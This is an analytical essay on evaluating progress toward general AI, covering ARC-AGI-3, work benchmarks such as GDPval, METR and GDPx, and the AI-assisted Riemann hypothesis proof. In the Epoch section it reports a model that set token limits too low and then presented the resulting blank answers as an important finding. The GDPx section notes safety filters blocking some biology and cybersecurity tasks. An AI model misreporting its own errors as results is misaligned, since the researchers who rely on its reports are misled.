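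The standard harness is better suited to comparing models, although it partly measures how well a model takes notes. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra gets a perfect score when it can keep its reasoning. A customer choosing between them would learn more from testing each with its own software.

The format of the input may also matter. People look at a picture, while the model gets thousands of numbers. Banwait had Gemini 3.1 Pro play the first level of ls20 in several formats. The model used 200 to 300 actions when given the numbers and never reached the goal. It needed 12 to 24 actions with a picture, and 6 when it also had a description of the layout and could run code. A person needs about 10. Banwait concludes that perception holds models back more than planning does.

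This was a single trial in each format. ARC Prize draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that the Duke harness couldn't have raised a score from 0% to 97.1% using the same text if models couldn't read the grids. But this isn't decisive, because the harness let the model process its observations with code, which could make up for poor perception. Either way, a score of 0% in March was weak evidence that the underlying network couldn't learn, since different software around the same network could produce a very different result.

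In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens in the game, and use the program to plan. They report that GPT-5.6 Sol scores 95.35% on the public games with this harness, compared with 13.3% with the standard one, without any change to the model's parameters. However, when a game scored below 80%, they reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, and ARC Prize hasn't verified the score. Developers can also adjust a harness to the public games while they build it, so the score is weak evidence of how well the system would do on the private ones.

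### Ability, practice or a narrow test

If LLM-based systems can really learn new games, they should succeed on private games that differ from the public ones, without endless trial and error. Astra did this with the provider's harness. At its maximum reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more actions than people to explore them. The finding largely rules out blind search as an explanation of how these models solve the games. The winner of a 2025 preview contest, which scored 12.58% on hidden games, explored as widely as it could, using a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen.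 An agent that plays this way wastes far too many actions to match people.

Astra's notes also suggest that it builds a model of each game. It invented a compact notation for the positions of objects and the order of planned moves. One note records the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and what the player is carrying. In the PRO-LONG harness, Astra wrote a program to find routes through tu93, a maze with guards. It later added programs for combat and patrol movements, and another to compare its predictions with the screen.

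However, action counts leave out the cost of thinking. Running Astra on the 55 semi-private games cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Those prices include company margins and the testers' time, so they aren't a direct comparison of the efficiency of brains and computers. The action counts show that Astra needed little experience with each game, but not that it used few resources overall.

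A more skeptical explanation is that developers trained their models on so many similar tasks that the test tasks were no longer really new. ARC Prize believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not the developers intended it. Developers can have a model generate puzzles and solve them, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. Millions of repetitions could cover most of the kinds of puzzle in a test. The model would then have little left to learn during the test, even if it had never seen the actual questions.

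ARC Prize's evidence comes from testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The instructions didn't mention ARC-AGI or explain which color each number stood for. Yet in its reasoning the model labeled 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC-AGI's color coding. This match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the model's training data must have included material about the benchmark.

Dense practice is a less certain conclusion, because a model could have picked up the color code from public puzzles and web discussions of them, without any special training. The practice explanation has better support for the smaller systems, since the 2025 contest winners described earlier used hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles. For leading commercial models, the Gemini evidence proves familiarity with the format but not how much that familiarity contributed to the score.

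If practice explained most of the ARC-AGI-3 results too, scores should drop on games unlike those the developers prepared for. This happens with some systems. Banwait's agent, which runs on an open model, scored 59.4% in one run through the public games but 16.53% on the hidden ones in the contest. The hidden games are harder, so overfitting may not explain the whole gap. But Astra scored 99.9% on semi-private games that the designers had deliberately made unlike the public ones.

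OpenAI still had more than five months between the launch of ARC-AGI-3 and the release of Astra, and it knew that its models did badly on the games. It could have created a wide range of practice games in that time. Outsiders can't rule this out, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data.

The action counts can't rule it out either. Chollet's formula counts all the relevant experience a system has had, including its training, while the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions within the game. Someone who has played a thousand puzzle games will need fewer actions in the next one than a beginner. Astra's ability to finish levels in about half the usual number of actions could come from this kind of practice. (The human testers had presumably played games before too, but nobody has measured how much that helped them.)

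At least some of the progress did not come from extra practice. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two memory settings without changing the model. OpenAI also reports that Sol completed a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after Sol's training data ended. This is mild evidence that Sol can adapt outside the benchmark, although the game is a sequel to a well-known one.

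It is also possible that ARC-AGI never captured general intelligence, in which case narrow systems should be able to do well on it. The 2026 contest supports this. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the contest's public leaderboards, which publish results without revealing the test tasks. The agent uses an open LLM, compressed so that it can play the ARC-AGI-3 games on a single graphics card. For the grid puzzles, it writes programs that transform the input, tests them, and revises the results. In the games, it tries short sequences of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code.

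This agent learns about each game as it plays, but people designed much of how it learns. Frieder attributes the scores to many choices about design and training rather than to any single component. For one selected entry in each part of the contest, Frieder also trained the model further with reinforcement learning. Banwait's agent, which scored 16.53%, uses the same underlying LLM, so a lot depends on the system built around the LLM. Few people would call either agent an AGI. A score of about 75% on hidden games is therefore not sufficient for general intelligence, and there is no obvious reason why a perfect score would be.

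The benchmark does measure something important. It separated reasoning models from ordinary LLMs when ordinary LLMs were doing well on many other tests. Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game from a few dozen actions is also a useful ability, even if the games are much simpler than the world. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and a definite end. It warned at launch that solving them wouldn't prove that a system was an AGI, and it doesn't claim that Astra is one.

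ARC Prize describes the gap between AI and human intelligence as "definitionally a moving target" and is already developing ARC-AGI-4. Critics could object that it treats failure as evidence that AI falls short, then replaces the test when AI succeeds, but this is consistent if the test measures something necessary, though not sufficient, for AGI. Similarly, a person who can't see the top line of an eye chart has poor vision, but may still need glasses even if they can read it. However, a failure only counts against the model if the test conditions didn't cause it, and the harness results show that those conditions caused a large part of the failures on ARC-AGI-3.

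The record also gives mixed evidence on whether AI needs a new design. Base LLMs never mastered even the 2019 puzzles, however much developers scaled them, so Chollet was right that more of the same training wouldn't be enough. Developers succeeded by training LLMs to reason and letting them keep that reasoning. Someone who counts these changes as a new design can claim that ARC-AGI showed the need for one. But the systems that solved it still have an LLM at their core, and only months earlier ARC Prize had argued in *ARC-AGI-3* that such systems remained tied to the domains their training covered.

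Astra's scores on private games seem inconsistent with the strongest form of that argument. But we can't tell from them how different a new problem can be before the model fails, because we don't know how similar its training was to the games. OpenAI could disclose whether it trained Astra on similar games. Independent testers could also build games with different kinds of rules after a model's training has ended, and measure how quickly its performance falls as the games become less familiar.

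## Real work and new discoveries as tests of general ability

Unlike the ARC-AGI-3 games, a job often has no fixed rules or definite end. Several researchers would rather judge AI by what it does outside puzzles and exams. Some give it work that people do for pay, and others look for new discoveries made by AI. Both kinds of evidence seem closer to what most people mean by general ability, but they are harder to collect and compare.

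### Professional tasks

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to compare AI models with professionals in 44 occupations from nine large sectors of the US economy. People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations wrote tasks based on their own work. A lawyer, for example, might supply the documents for a case and ask for a brief. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. Another expert in the same occupation compares the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

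A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%, and GPT-5 scored 38.8%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Counting ties as successes raises scores, so two equally good professionals who tied 20% of the time would each score 60% against the other. But a model only as good as the professionals would have to tie about two-thirds of the comparisons to score 83%, so GPT-5.4 was probably better than they were at these tasks.

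GPT-5.4's results on GDPval don't show that it could do their jobs, because the tasks come with full instructions and the right files, and the model submits only one attempt. In most offices, the work also includes finding out what the client wants and revising the first draft when the client dislikes it.

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, tests AI on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including animation, architecture and game design. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11 hours. The AI gets the original brief and files, and human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

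The best agent in the first round, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. GPT-5 had scored 38.8% on GDPval a month earlier, so progress can't explain the difference. The freelance projects often call for video or 3D files, which the models of the time handled badly, and many are much longer than GDPval's tasks. About 46% of the failures involved poor quality and about 36% incomplete work. These results are too old to be good evidence about the models of late 2026, but they show how much a claim about "real work" can depend on which work the tester picks.

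### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

The evaluation group METR puts tasks of different kinds on one scale by measuring how long each takes a skilled person. METR's testers timed people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from a few seconds to many hours. They then ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve to the successes and failures:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \log_2(h/t)}}$$

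Here $t$ is the time a task takes a person, $p(t)$ is the agent's estimated chance of success, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls each time the task length doubles. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the chance is 50%. The curve is logistic, as in item response theory, with the logarithm of task length used as the measure of difficulty.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 4 hours and $\beta = 1$. It succeeds on 50% of 4-hour tasks, 27% of 8-hour tasks and 12% of 16-hour tasks. Its success rate reaches 80% on tasks of about an hour and a half, and 99% only on tasks of about 10 minutes. So a 4-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent can reliably complete half a day's work. Task length is also the time a person would take, and the agent might finish a 4-hour task in a few minutes.

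METR's 2025 paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching roughly one hour. In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but with a confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because METR had too few tasks that the model still failed, which makes it hard to tell at what task length its success rate drops. Saturation therefore affects this measure too, and fixing it is expensive because someone has to pay skilled people to spend days on each new task to measure how long it takes.

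The curve is also based on the assumption that length is the main thing that makes a task hard. This works fairly well for software tasks with automatic scoring. But a wedding speech takes an hour or two to write, and we can't predict from a model's horizon on coding tasks whether its speech will be any good.

### Passing the tests and being useful

METR has compared automatic benchmark scores with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts. In the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, an agent fixes a reported bug in a real open-source project, and the fix passes if the project's tests pass. METR asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written fixes. They would have rejected about half of those that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the fact that maintainers also reject some good human fixes.

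The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their code after the review. Some rejected fixes might have needed only small changes. Still, given the comparison, code that passes SWE-bench looks more like a promising first draft than finished work.

An earlier METR experiment measured usefulness more directly. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterward they believed it had made them about 20% faster. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with better tools, many developers left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the remaining tasks were not a fair sample. The tools have improved a great deal since the original experiment, but the developers' misjudgment is a reason not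 to replace benchmarks with users' impressions.

Epoch AI ran something closer to a job trial by testing models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and the testers graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in the October round (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

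Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, and on average their work met 65% of the items on the rubric. At Epoch that counts as failure, because a manager would have rejected every piece or sent it back. In a small pilot experiment on other AI models, for example, Astra gave the models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. A human researcher might also set the limit too low, but a good one would look into why a fifth of the results were blank before writing them up.

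Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the next round met the standard for employees, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This weakens the reply that combining enough benchmarks, as the index does, solves the problem of narrow tests. The index may still rank models correctly, but a record score on it in November didn't mean that a model could replace an Epoch employee.

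Epoch's researchers dropped one task from their test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try and Epoch now partly automates that step. This makes sense if the aim is to find the remaining gaps, but it means the average leaves out some of what AI has learned to do. Similarly, Humanity's Last Exam started with only questions that the models of the time couldn't answer. Eleven tasks at one small research organization are also a narrow sample of work.

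Hong and colleagues think the 65% may help explain why AI's economic impact has lagged behind its benchmark scores. A model saves little time if someone still has to find and fix each mistake, and the time saved jumps once its work no longer needs fixing. This is plausible, but slow adoption by companies could also explain the lag.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest work benchmark, which has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and AI research. Kan and colleagues object to choosing occupations by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, because many kinds of work may never justify paying for the most expensive models. They deliberately leave out government and real estate. The best model scored 12% when the research firm SemiAnalysis launched GDPx on November 1, and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% by November 26.

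That low score is partly due to the companies' safety filters, which block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. GDPx counts a blocked task as a failure. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking without the three affected fields, and reasonably point out that a customer cares about refusals while someone measuring intelligence might not. GDPx is well suited to separating the strongest models, but GDPval is a better starting point for testing general ability because it covers a wider range of jobs, and a system could be excellent at chip design but useless at running an office.

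### Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI Test

All these tests fix the tasks in advance. In *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng instead proposes letting a judge invent a job. The test subject gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. Over several days, the judge might train the subject as a call center operator, then give it feedback on the calls it takes. A computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person given the same experience.

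Ng thinks the original Turing test rewarded the wrong thing. At the Loebner Prize, a contest that ran the test, programs did better if they imitated human typing errors. Someone running a call center doesn't care about typing errors but would notice if customers hung up angry. The training period is an even better idea, because it checks whether the system can learn a job during the test, which GDPval doesn't try to do.

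Ng leaves open how many jobs a system must pass. A system that could match skilled people in 80% of the jobs judges might choose would have an 80% chance of passing one trial, about a 33% chance of passing five in a row, and only an 11% chance of passing ten in a row. A company could run one trial, pass it and announce AGI even though its system still failed at one job in five. Ten or more trials would make this a serious test, but each trial would need several days, a judge and a human professional for comparison.

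Different judges would also set jobs of different difficulty. This is a bigger problem for tracking progress than for deciding whether a system is an AGI. A system that matched skilled people should pass with any reasonable judge, but if last year's model passed five trials out of ten and this year's passes six, nobody can tell whether the model improved or the judges set easier jobs.

### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

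In these results, models do better when success is easy to define. In Epoch's tests, they were stronger at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgment. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from, but when asked for one in the same style, it put in so much information that the chart was hard to read, while a human designer made a simple one.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable tasks, which a program can check reliably, and open-ended ones. They think this gap matters a lot for forecasts of AI improving itself, since most tests of that ability use verifiable tasks. Their CRUX project instead gives agents long, messy assignments. In its first results on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote.

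There is good reason to expect such a gap, because reasoning models train largely on checkable problems, and there is no equally reliable way to check a research plan or a graphic. But Kapoor and colleagues' evidence that the gap exists is stronger than their evidence that it is growing. Models could be improving on both kinds of task and be further along on one. To show that the gap is growing, researchers would have to measure both kinds on comparable scales over time, and a pass rate in coding isn't comparable with a reviewer's verdict on a paper. Human researchers also often have papers rejected, so the CRUX result needs a comparison with papers by people given the same assignment.

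Even experts often disagree about what good open-ended work looks like. Anthropic built a test called TASTE, in which a model predicts which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. At first, the researchers' ratings agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Having the raters discuss their scores, and keeping only the scores they felt confident about, raised agreement to 68%. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and Anthropic estimates that researchers agree with its answers 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60% at its highest reasoning setting.

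The low score could mean that Fable 5 has poor research judgment, or that its judgment is good but differs from the researchers'. TASTE can't show which is true because it measures agreement with people. One way to find out is to let the model choose experiments and look at the results.

A tester could have the model design the experiments and draw the conclusions, while the same coding agent does the programming every time. Human researchers would get the same agent and computing power. If the model made more progress than they did, that would be strong evidence that it knew which experiments were worth running.

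Such a test would still leave out part of research. Its tasks would need goals that testers can score to measure progress, whereas the papers in CRUX had to convince a reviewer. The testers would also have chosen the questions, which is often the hardest part of research.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Choosing the question matters even more in mathematics. Someone solving a posed problem starts with a question stated precisely enough for others to recognize a correct answer, but mathematicians also have to invent the concepts needed to ask such questions.

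Bernhard Riemann did the second in 1859. Mathematicians already knew that a certain infinite sum, now called the zeta function, was connected to the prime numbers. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers and found that the points where it equals zero determine how the primes are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of these zeros, except for some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If this is true, the number of primes below any large number stays very close to a known estimate. Nobody could have asked whether the zeros lie on that line before Riemann connected them to the primes.

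On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. It followed six months of unusually fast progress. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, lists an OpenAI model's resolution of the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May, the Navier–Stokes result in September and 706 significant results that OpenAI released at once in October. Even so, most people were surprised. A group of forecasters with strong track records had put only a 10% chance on any further Millennium problem falling by the end of the year. (These are seven famous problems with a $1 million prize for each.)

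Here is how the work was divided, as far as anyone outside can tell:

- **Choosing the problem.** Alpöge had wanted to solve it since his student days, and Claude joined a search that already had a goal.
- **Finding the approach.** Alpöge steered the search toward combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and found the part of the real problem that resembled it.
- **Getting it to work.** A classic argument for a related problem relies on counting how many times an expression is zero at the same point. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The two of them looked for one by linking together operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested that the chain should grow with the size of the problem, as its square root. Alpöge says Claude made dozens of contributions that amazed him.
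- **Technical knowledge.** Claude handled advanced areas in which Alpöge says he has little expertise. He announced the result before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it.
- **Writing and checking.** Alpöge and Claude wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Other mathematicians then checked it independently.

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This division of the work is less certain than the proof, because most of it comes from Alpöge's own account and a timeline that Claude put together for him. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and even a neutral person would find it hard to remember who thought of what during weeks of conversation.

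The proof is correct. Its roughly 17 million lines are far too many for anyone to read, but the checks don't require that. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes compiling all 175,187 files, confirming that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and running the proof through two separate checking programs. None of these checks found an error. Because a correct proof of the wrong statement would be worthless, other reviewers checked the statement too, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that they confirmed the theorem in the code is the Riemann hypothesis.

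An earlier result involved much less human help. In August, Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, asked Claude to attack the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved a new result about how many of the zeros lie on the line. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 copies of itself vet its approaches, while the people mostly told it things like "keep going". The paper, with Claude (2026) as its author, credits Claude with the argument and its verification, and Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Two Anthropic mathematicians put the result in context and took responsibility for presenting it.

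In the clearest case of a model working mostly alone, the discovery was real but smaller than the famous proof, which a model and an expert produced together. The model's part in that proof is still remarkable, because making an approach work is an achievement even when someone else suggested it.

### Whether the proof contained a new idea

The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before. In October, Tao still thought the problem needed something beyond current AI, and speculated that people and AI might solve it together around 2050.

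Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. Zador, who isn't a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's at chess. On this view, proving a theorem means searching through an enormous number of branching arguments for one that leads from the axioms to the theorem, and a model that has read widely in every field can search more of them. To illustrate, Zador used Claude to map five computer-checked proofs onto 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29% of its links joined steps in different fields.

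The map supports the idea that the proof is unusually broad, but it is rough. It assigns steps to fields largely by the names of files and results, and an enormous proof may look broader than a short one just because it has to build up a lot of background in Lean. Breadth also doesn't rule out a new idea. Tao's second possibility was a new connection between areas, and we would expect to find one in a proof with many links across fields. The comparison with Deep Blue also seems too simple. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, but a mathematician can introduce any definition at any step, so a search wouldn't get far without a good sense of what to try.

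It is too early to say which description is right. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft that explained much of the argument in ordinary mathematical terms, but it still rested on 13 statements whose proofs existed only in the code. The proof will count as invention as well as problem-solving if readers find a powerful new concept in it. They would then have to find out whether the concept came from Alpöge, Claude or the two together.

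Either way, as with the Navier–Stokes proof, the model can't have memorized the answer. We can learn less from the result about the range of tasks LLM-based systems can do. Williams suggests that AI might be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. A model can use Lean to check whether a step in a proof is valid, but no comparable tool exists for checking wedding plans.

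### Deriving general relativity from the knowledge of 1911

Demis Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. This requires more than a proof, yet the tester knows the right answer and the system can't have read it, a rare combination for a test of invention. General relativity also makes predictions that a tester can check against facts known in 1911, such as a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain.

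The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein realized in 1907 that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and in 1911 he published a paper on how gravity bends light. The mathematics of curved spaces also existed by then. A system with a 1911 cutoff would have the central idea in its training data and would have to finish the theory. To test whether the system could find the idea itself, the tester would need a cutoff before 1907.

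Researchers have run a few small experiments with models trained only on old text. A team led from the University of Zurich built the Ranke-4B models, whose training data ends in 1913 or later, mainly for studying history. In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, which they trained on English text from before 1931. Given some example programs in Python, a computer language from the 1990s, talkie could write a few very simple new ones. This is modest but clean evidence that a model can learn something absent from its training data. Keeping later text out of that data proved difficult, and an early version had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933.

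Michael Hla came closest to Hassabis's test, with a small model trained on text from before 1900. When Hla described the results of landmark physics experiments, the model sometimes answered that light comes in definite amounts of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Hla considered the model too small for meaningful reasoning. Even with a larger model, a tester who knows which experiments led to relativity can give away much of the answer by choosing to mention them. If the model gives many answers, someone who knows the theory can also pick out the one that sounds like Einstein.

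A failure would be even harder to interpret than a success. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens, less than 2% of the 15 trillion used to train the 8-billion-parameter model described earlier, and much less text survives from before 1911. A model that failed Hassabis's test might lack the ability to invent, or it might just be weak because it had too little training data. Passing the test without hints would be very strong evidence that a system can invent, but failing it would not be a good reason to give up on LLMs.

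ARC Prize wants to test invention without these historical complications. Faisal reports that it is developing ARC-AGI-4 for launch in the first quarter of 2027, aimed at what it calls the invention gap, meaning tasks that can't be solved by applying known ideas. ARC Prize considers the 2026 proofs a sign that AI can now work through open problems exhaustively once someone has stated them formally. The invention gap is a fair description of what remains to be tested, but to score answers automatically, the benchmark's designers must know what a good answer looks like, so the ideas will be new to the system but not to them. Many of these ideas could turn out to be combinations of familiar ones, which would make ARC-AGI-4 a harder version of the earlier tests.

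### Are these just benchmarks?

Most of these proposals are benchmarks, if a benchmark is defined as a set of fixed tasks with a scoring rule. They differ from other benchmarks in their choice of tasks and, often, in their use of human graders.

| Proposal | Fixed tasks and scoring? | Can someone repeat it? | Would most adults pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Yes | Yes, with expert graders | Only in their own line of work |
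| Remote Labor Index | Yes | Yes, with human graders | No |
| METR's time horizon | Yes | Yes, until models pass nearly every task | Not on most of the software tasks |
| Epoch's work tasks | Yes, but staff replace some | Mainly by Epoch | No |
| Turing-AGI Test | No | Only with new jobs | Depends on the job |
| 1911 test | Yes, a single task | Yes, and with other discoveries | No |
| Proving an open conjecture | No | Never with the same one | No |

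The earlier worries about benchmarks still apply to tests based on real work. Companies can train for GDPval as easily as for an exam, and perhaps should, since getting better at legal briefs is useful in itself. Open conjectures are the exception, because they have no known answer to leak. But a company that announces a proof rarely says how many other problems its models failed to solve, which makes discoveries hard to interpret as evidence. Seven hundred results would show broad ability if they came from a thousand attempts, but something narrower if they came from a million. Results on a fixed test include the failures, so they give a better estimate of how often a system succeeds.

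The last column gives the strongest reason not to treat these tests as requirements for AGI. Almost no adult could prove the Riemann hypothesis or derive general relativity, and few could design a research project to Epoch's standard. Yet people are the usual example of general intelligence, so failing one of these tests can't show that a system lacks it unless we also say that most people lack it.

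A supporter can answer that an AGI should cover the whole human range, even though each person need only be good at some things. That is a reasonable requirement for replacing the workforce, but it is much stricter than "minimal AGI", which only has to match what people can typically do. Work tests for minimal AGI would need to use ordinary jobs, and should compare the AI with new recruits who get the same training. Ng's call center is closer to this than anything in GDPx. Passing such a test would be less impressive than passing one on a great conjecture, but failing it would be more informative, since millions of people have learned to do the job.

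## Whether benchmarks remain the only workable evidence of progress

Most of the alternatives in the table above are benchmarks too, and the rest are hard to repeat. A defender of benchmarks can turn this into a general argument:

1. A claim of progress needs comparisons that other people can repeat.
2. Repeatable comparisons need tasks and scoring rules fixed in advance.
3. Anything that has these is a benchmark.
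4. So any proposed replacement for benchmarks is either a benchmark itself or not repeatable.

Several researchers defend parts of this argument, usually with qualifications. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician Donoho (2023) credits the speed of AI progress to researchers sharing data, sharing code that anyone can rerun, and competing on challenges with a fixed score and a public leaderboard. Someone who hears about a new result can rerun the experiment within minutes, change something, and see whether the score goes up. Donoho thinks these habits matter more than the invention of deep learning, and that other methods would have improved in much the same way with the same investment. The second claim is hard to test because no other method has received that much investment.

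Donoho adds that a challenge isn't enough by itself. Some contests are so close that random tweaks can win, so other researchers need to inspect the winning code to learn whether the method was any good. The companies behind today's leading LLMs keep their training data and code secret, so outsiders can find out which model scored higher but usually not why. They also choose which scores to advertise. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes the benchmarks highlighted in model releases as a flexible way to tell a story about the model.

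Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, defends benchmarks on their record. In an essay about the book for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts the usual criticisms, including that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and transfer poorly to the real world. Statisticians advised locking test sets away, but AI researchers put them online and tuned models to them for years. Yet ImageNet guided real improvements for almost a decade. Hardt argues that this happened because a benchmark's ranking of models often holds up elsewhere, even though its scores are unreliable.

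Even if the argument works, it is a problem only for people who want to do without benchmarks altogether. It doesn't refute the measurement claim, because Step 3 defines "benchmark" broadly enough to include ARC-AGI-3, GDPval and DeepMind's plan for testing ten faculties. Someone could accept all four steps and still think that existing benchmarks can't show progress toward AGI and that the field needs very different ones.

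Step 1 is also ambiguous about what it means to repeat a comparison. Nguyen distinguishes getting the same numbers when someone else runs the same experiment from reaching the same conclusion when the setup changes. Getting the same numbers requires fixed tasks. But a claim about general ability should hold when the tasks change, so reaching the same conclusion matters more here.

### Rankings that hold up when scores don't

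Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether conclusions from ImageNet hold for a new set of photographs. They collected pictures from the same photo-sharing site and a similar period as the original, and hired workers through the same platform to check the labels. They then ran models from about a decade of research on 10,000 of the new images.

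Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, a loss equal to about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed. The original leader came third, and AlexNet, the 2012 model that started the deep learning boom, was 64th on both tests. A straight line describes the relationship well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

A model that scored 60% on the old test would get about 46% on the new one, while a model that scored 80% would get about 69%, a smaller drop. If researchers had merely been fitting their models to the old test images, the later models should lose more, because they had more chance to benefit from this. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, accuracy returned almost to its original level.

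Hardt's essay describes an even bigger change of tasks. Researchers used noisy web images to build ImageNot, a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

This strongly supports using benchmarks to choose between designs. It is less useful for AGI, because a ranking of models compares them only with each other, and most definitions of AGI refer to human performance. A model that beats people on the original ImageNet could do worse than they do on the new photographs if its accuracy falls more than theirs.

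*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests Instead* (2025) accepts Hardt's evidence about model rankings but argues that rankings are stable only when all the models train on the same data. The ImageNet models were trained on the same pictures, whereas LLM developers choose their own training data.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found that benchmarks often rank the same models differently, and that this can be partly fixed. They ran 61 open models on 24 benchmarks and measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.52, so two benchmarks typically disagreed about roughly a quarter of the pairs. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had a tau of only 0.55.

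Zhang and colleagues then gave every model the same preparation, training it on up to 50,000 practice examples from each benchmark before testing it on that benchmark. The average tau rose to 0.76, so the disagreements fell by half, to about 12% of pairs. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks rose to 0.84. This suggests that much of the original disagreement arose because some models had been trained more for certain tests. Hardt compares these models to students who cram for an exam and outscore better students who didn't.

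The method needs practice examples, which many newer benchmarks lack, although *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports similar gains in agreement from a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't need them. A harder problem is that companies often don't let outsiders train their models. The largest model Zhang and colleagues tested had 14 billion parameters, so we don't know whether the rankings of leading models would become as consistent.

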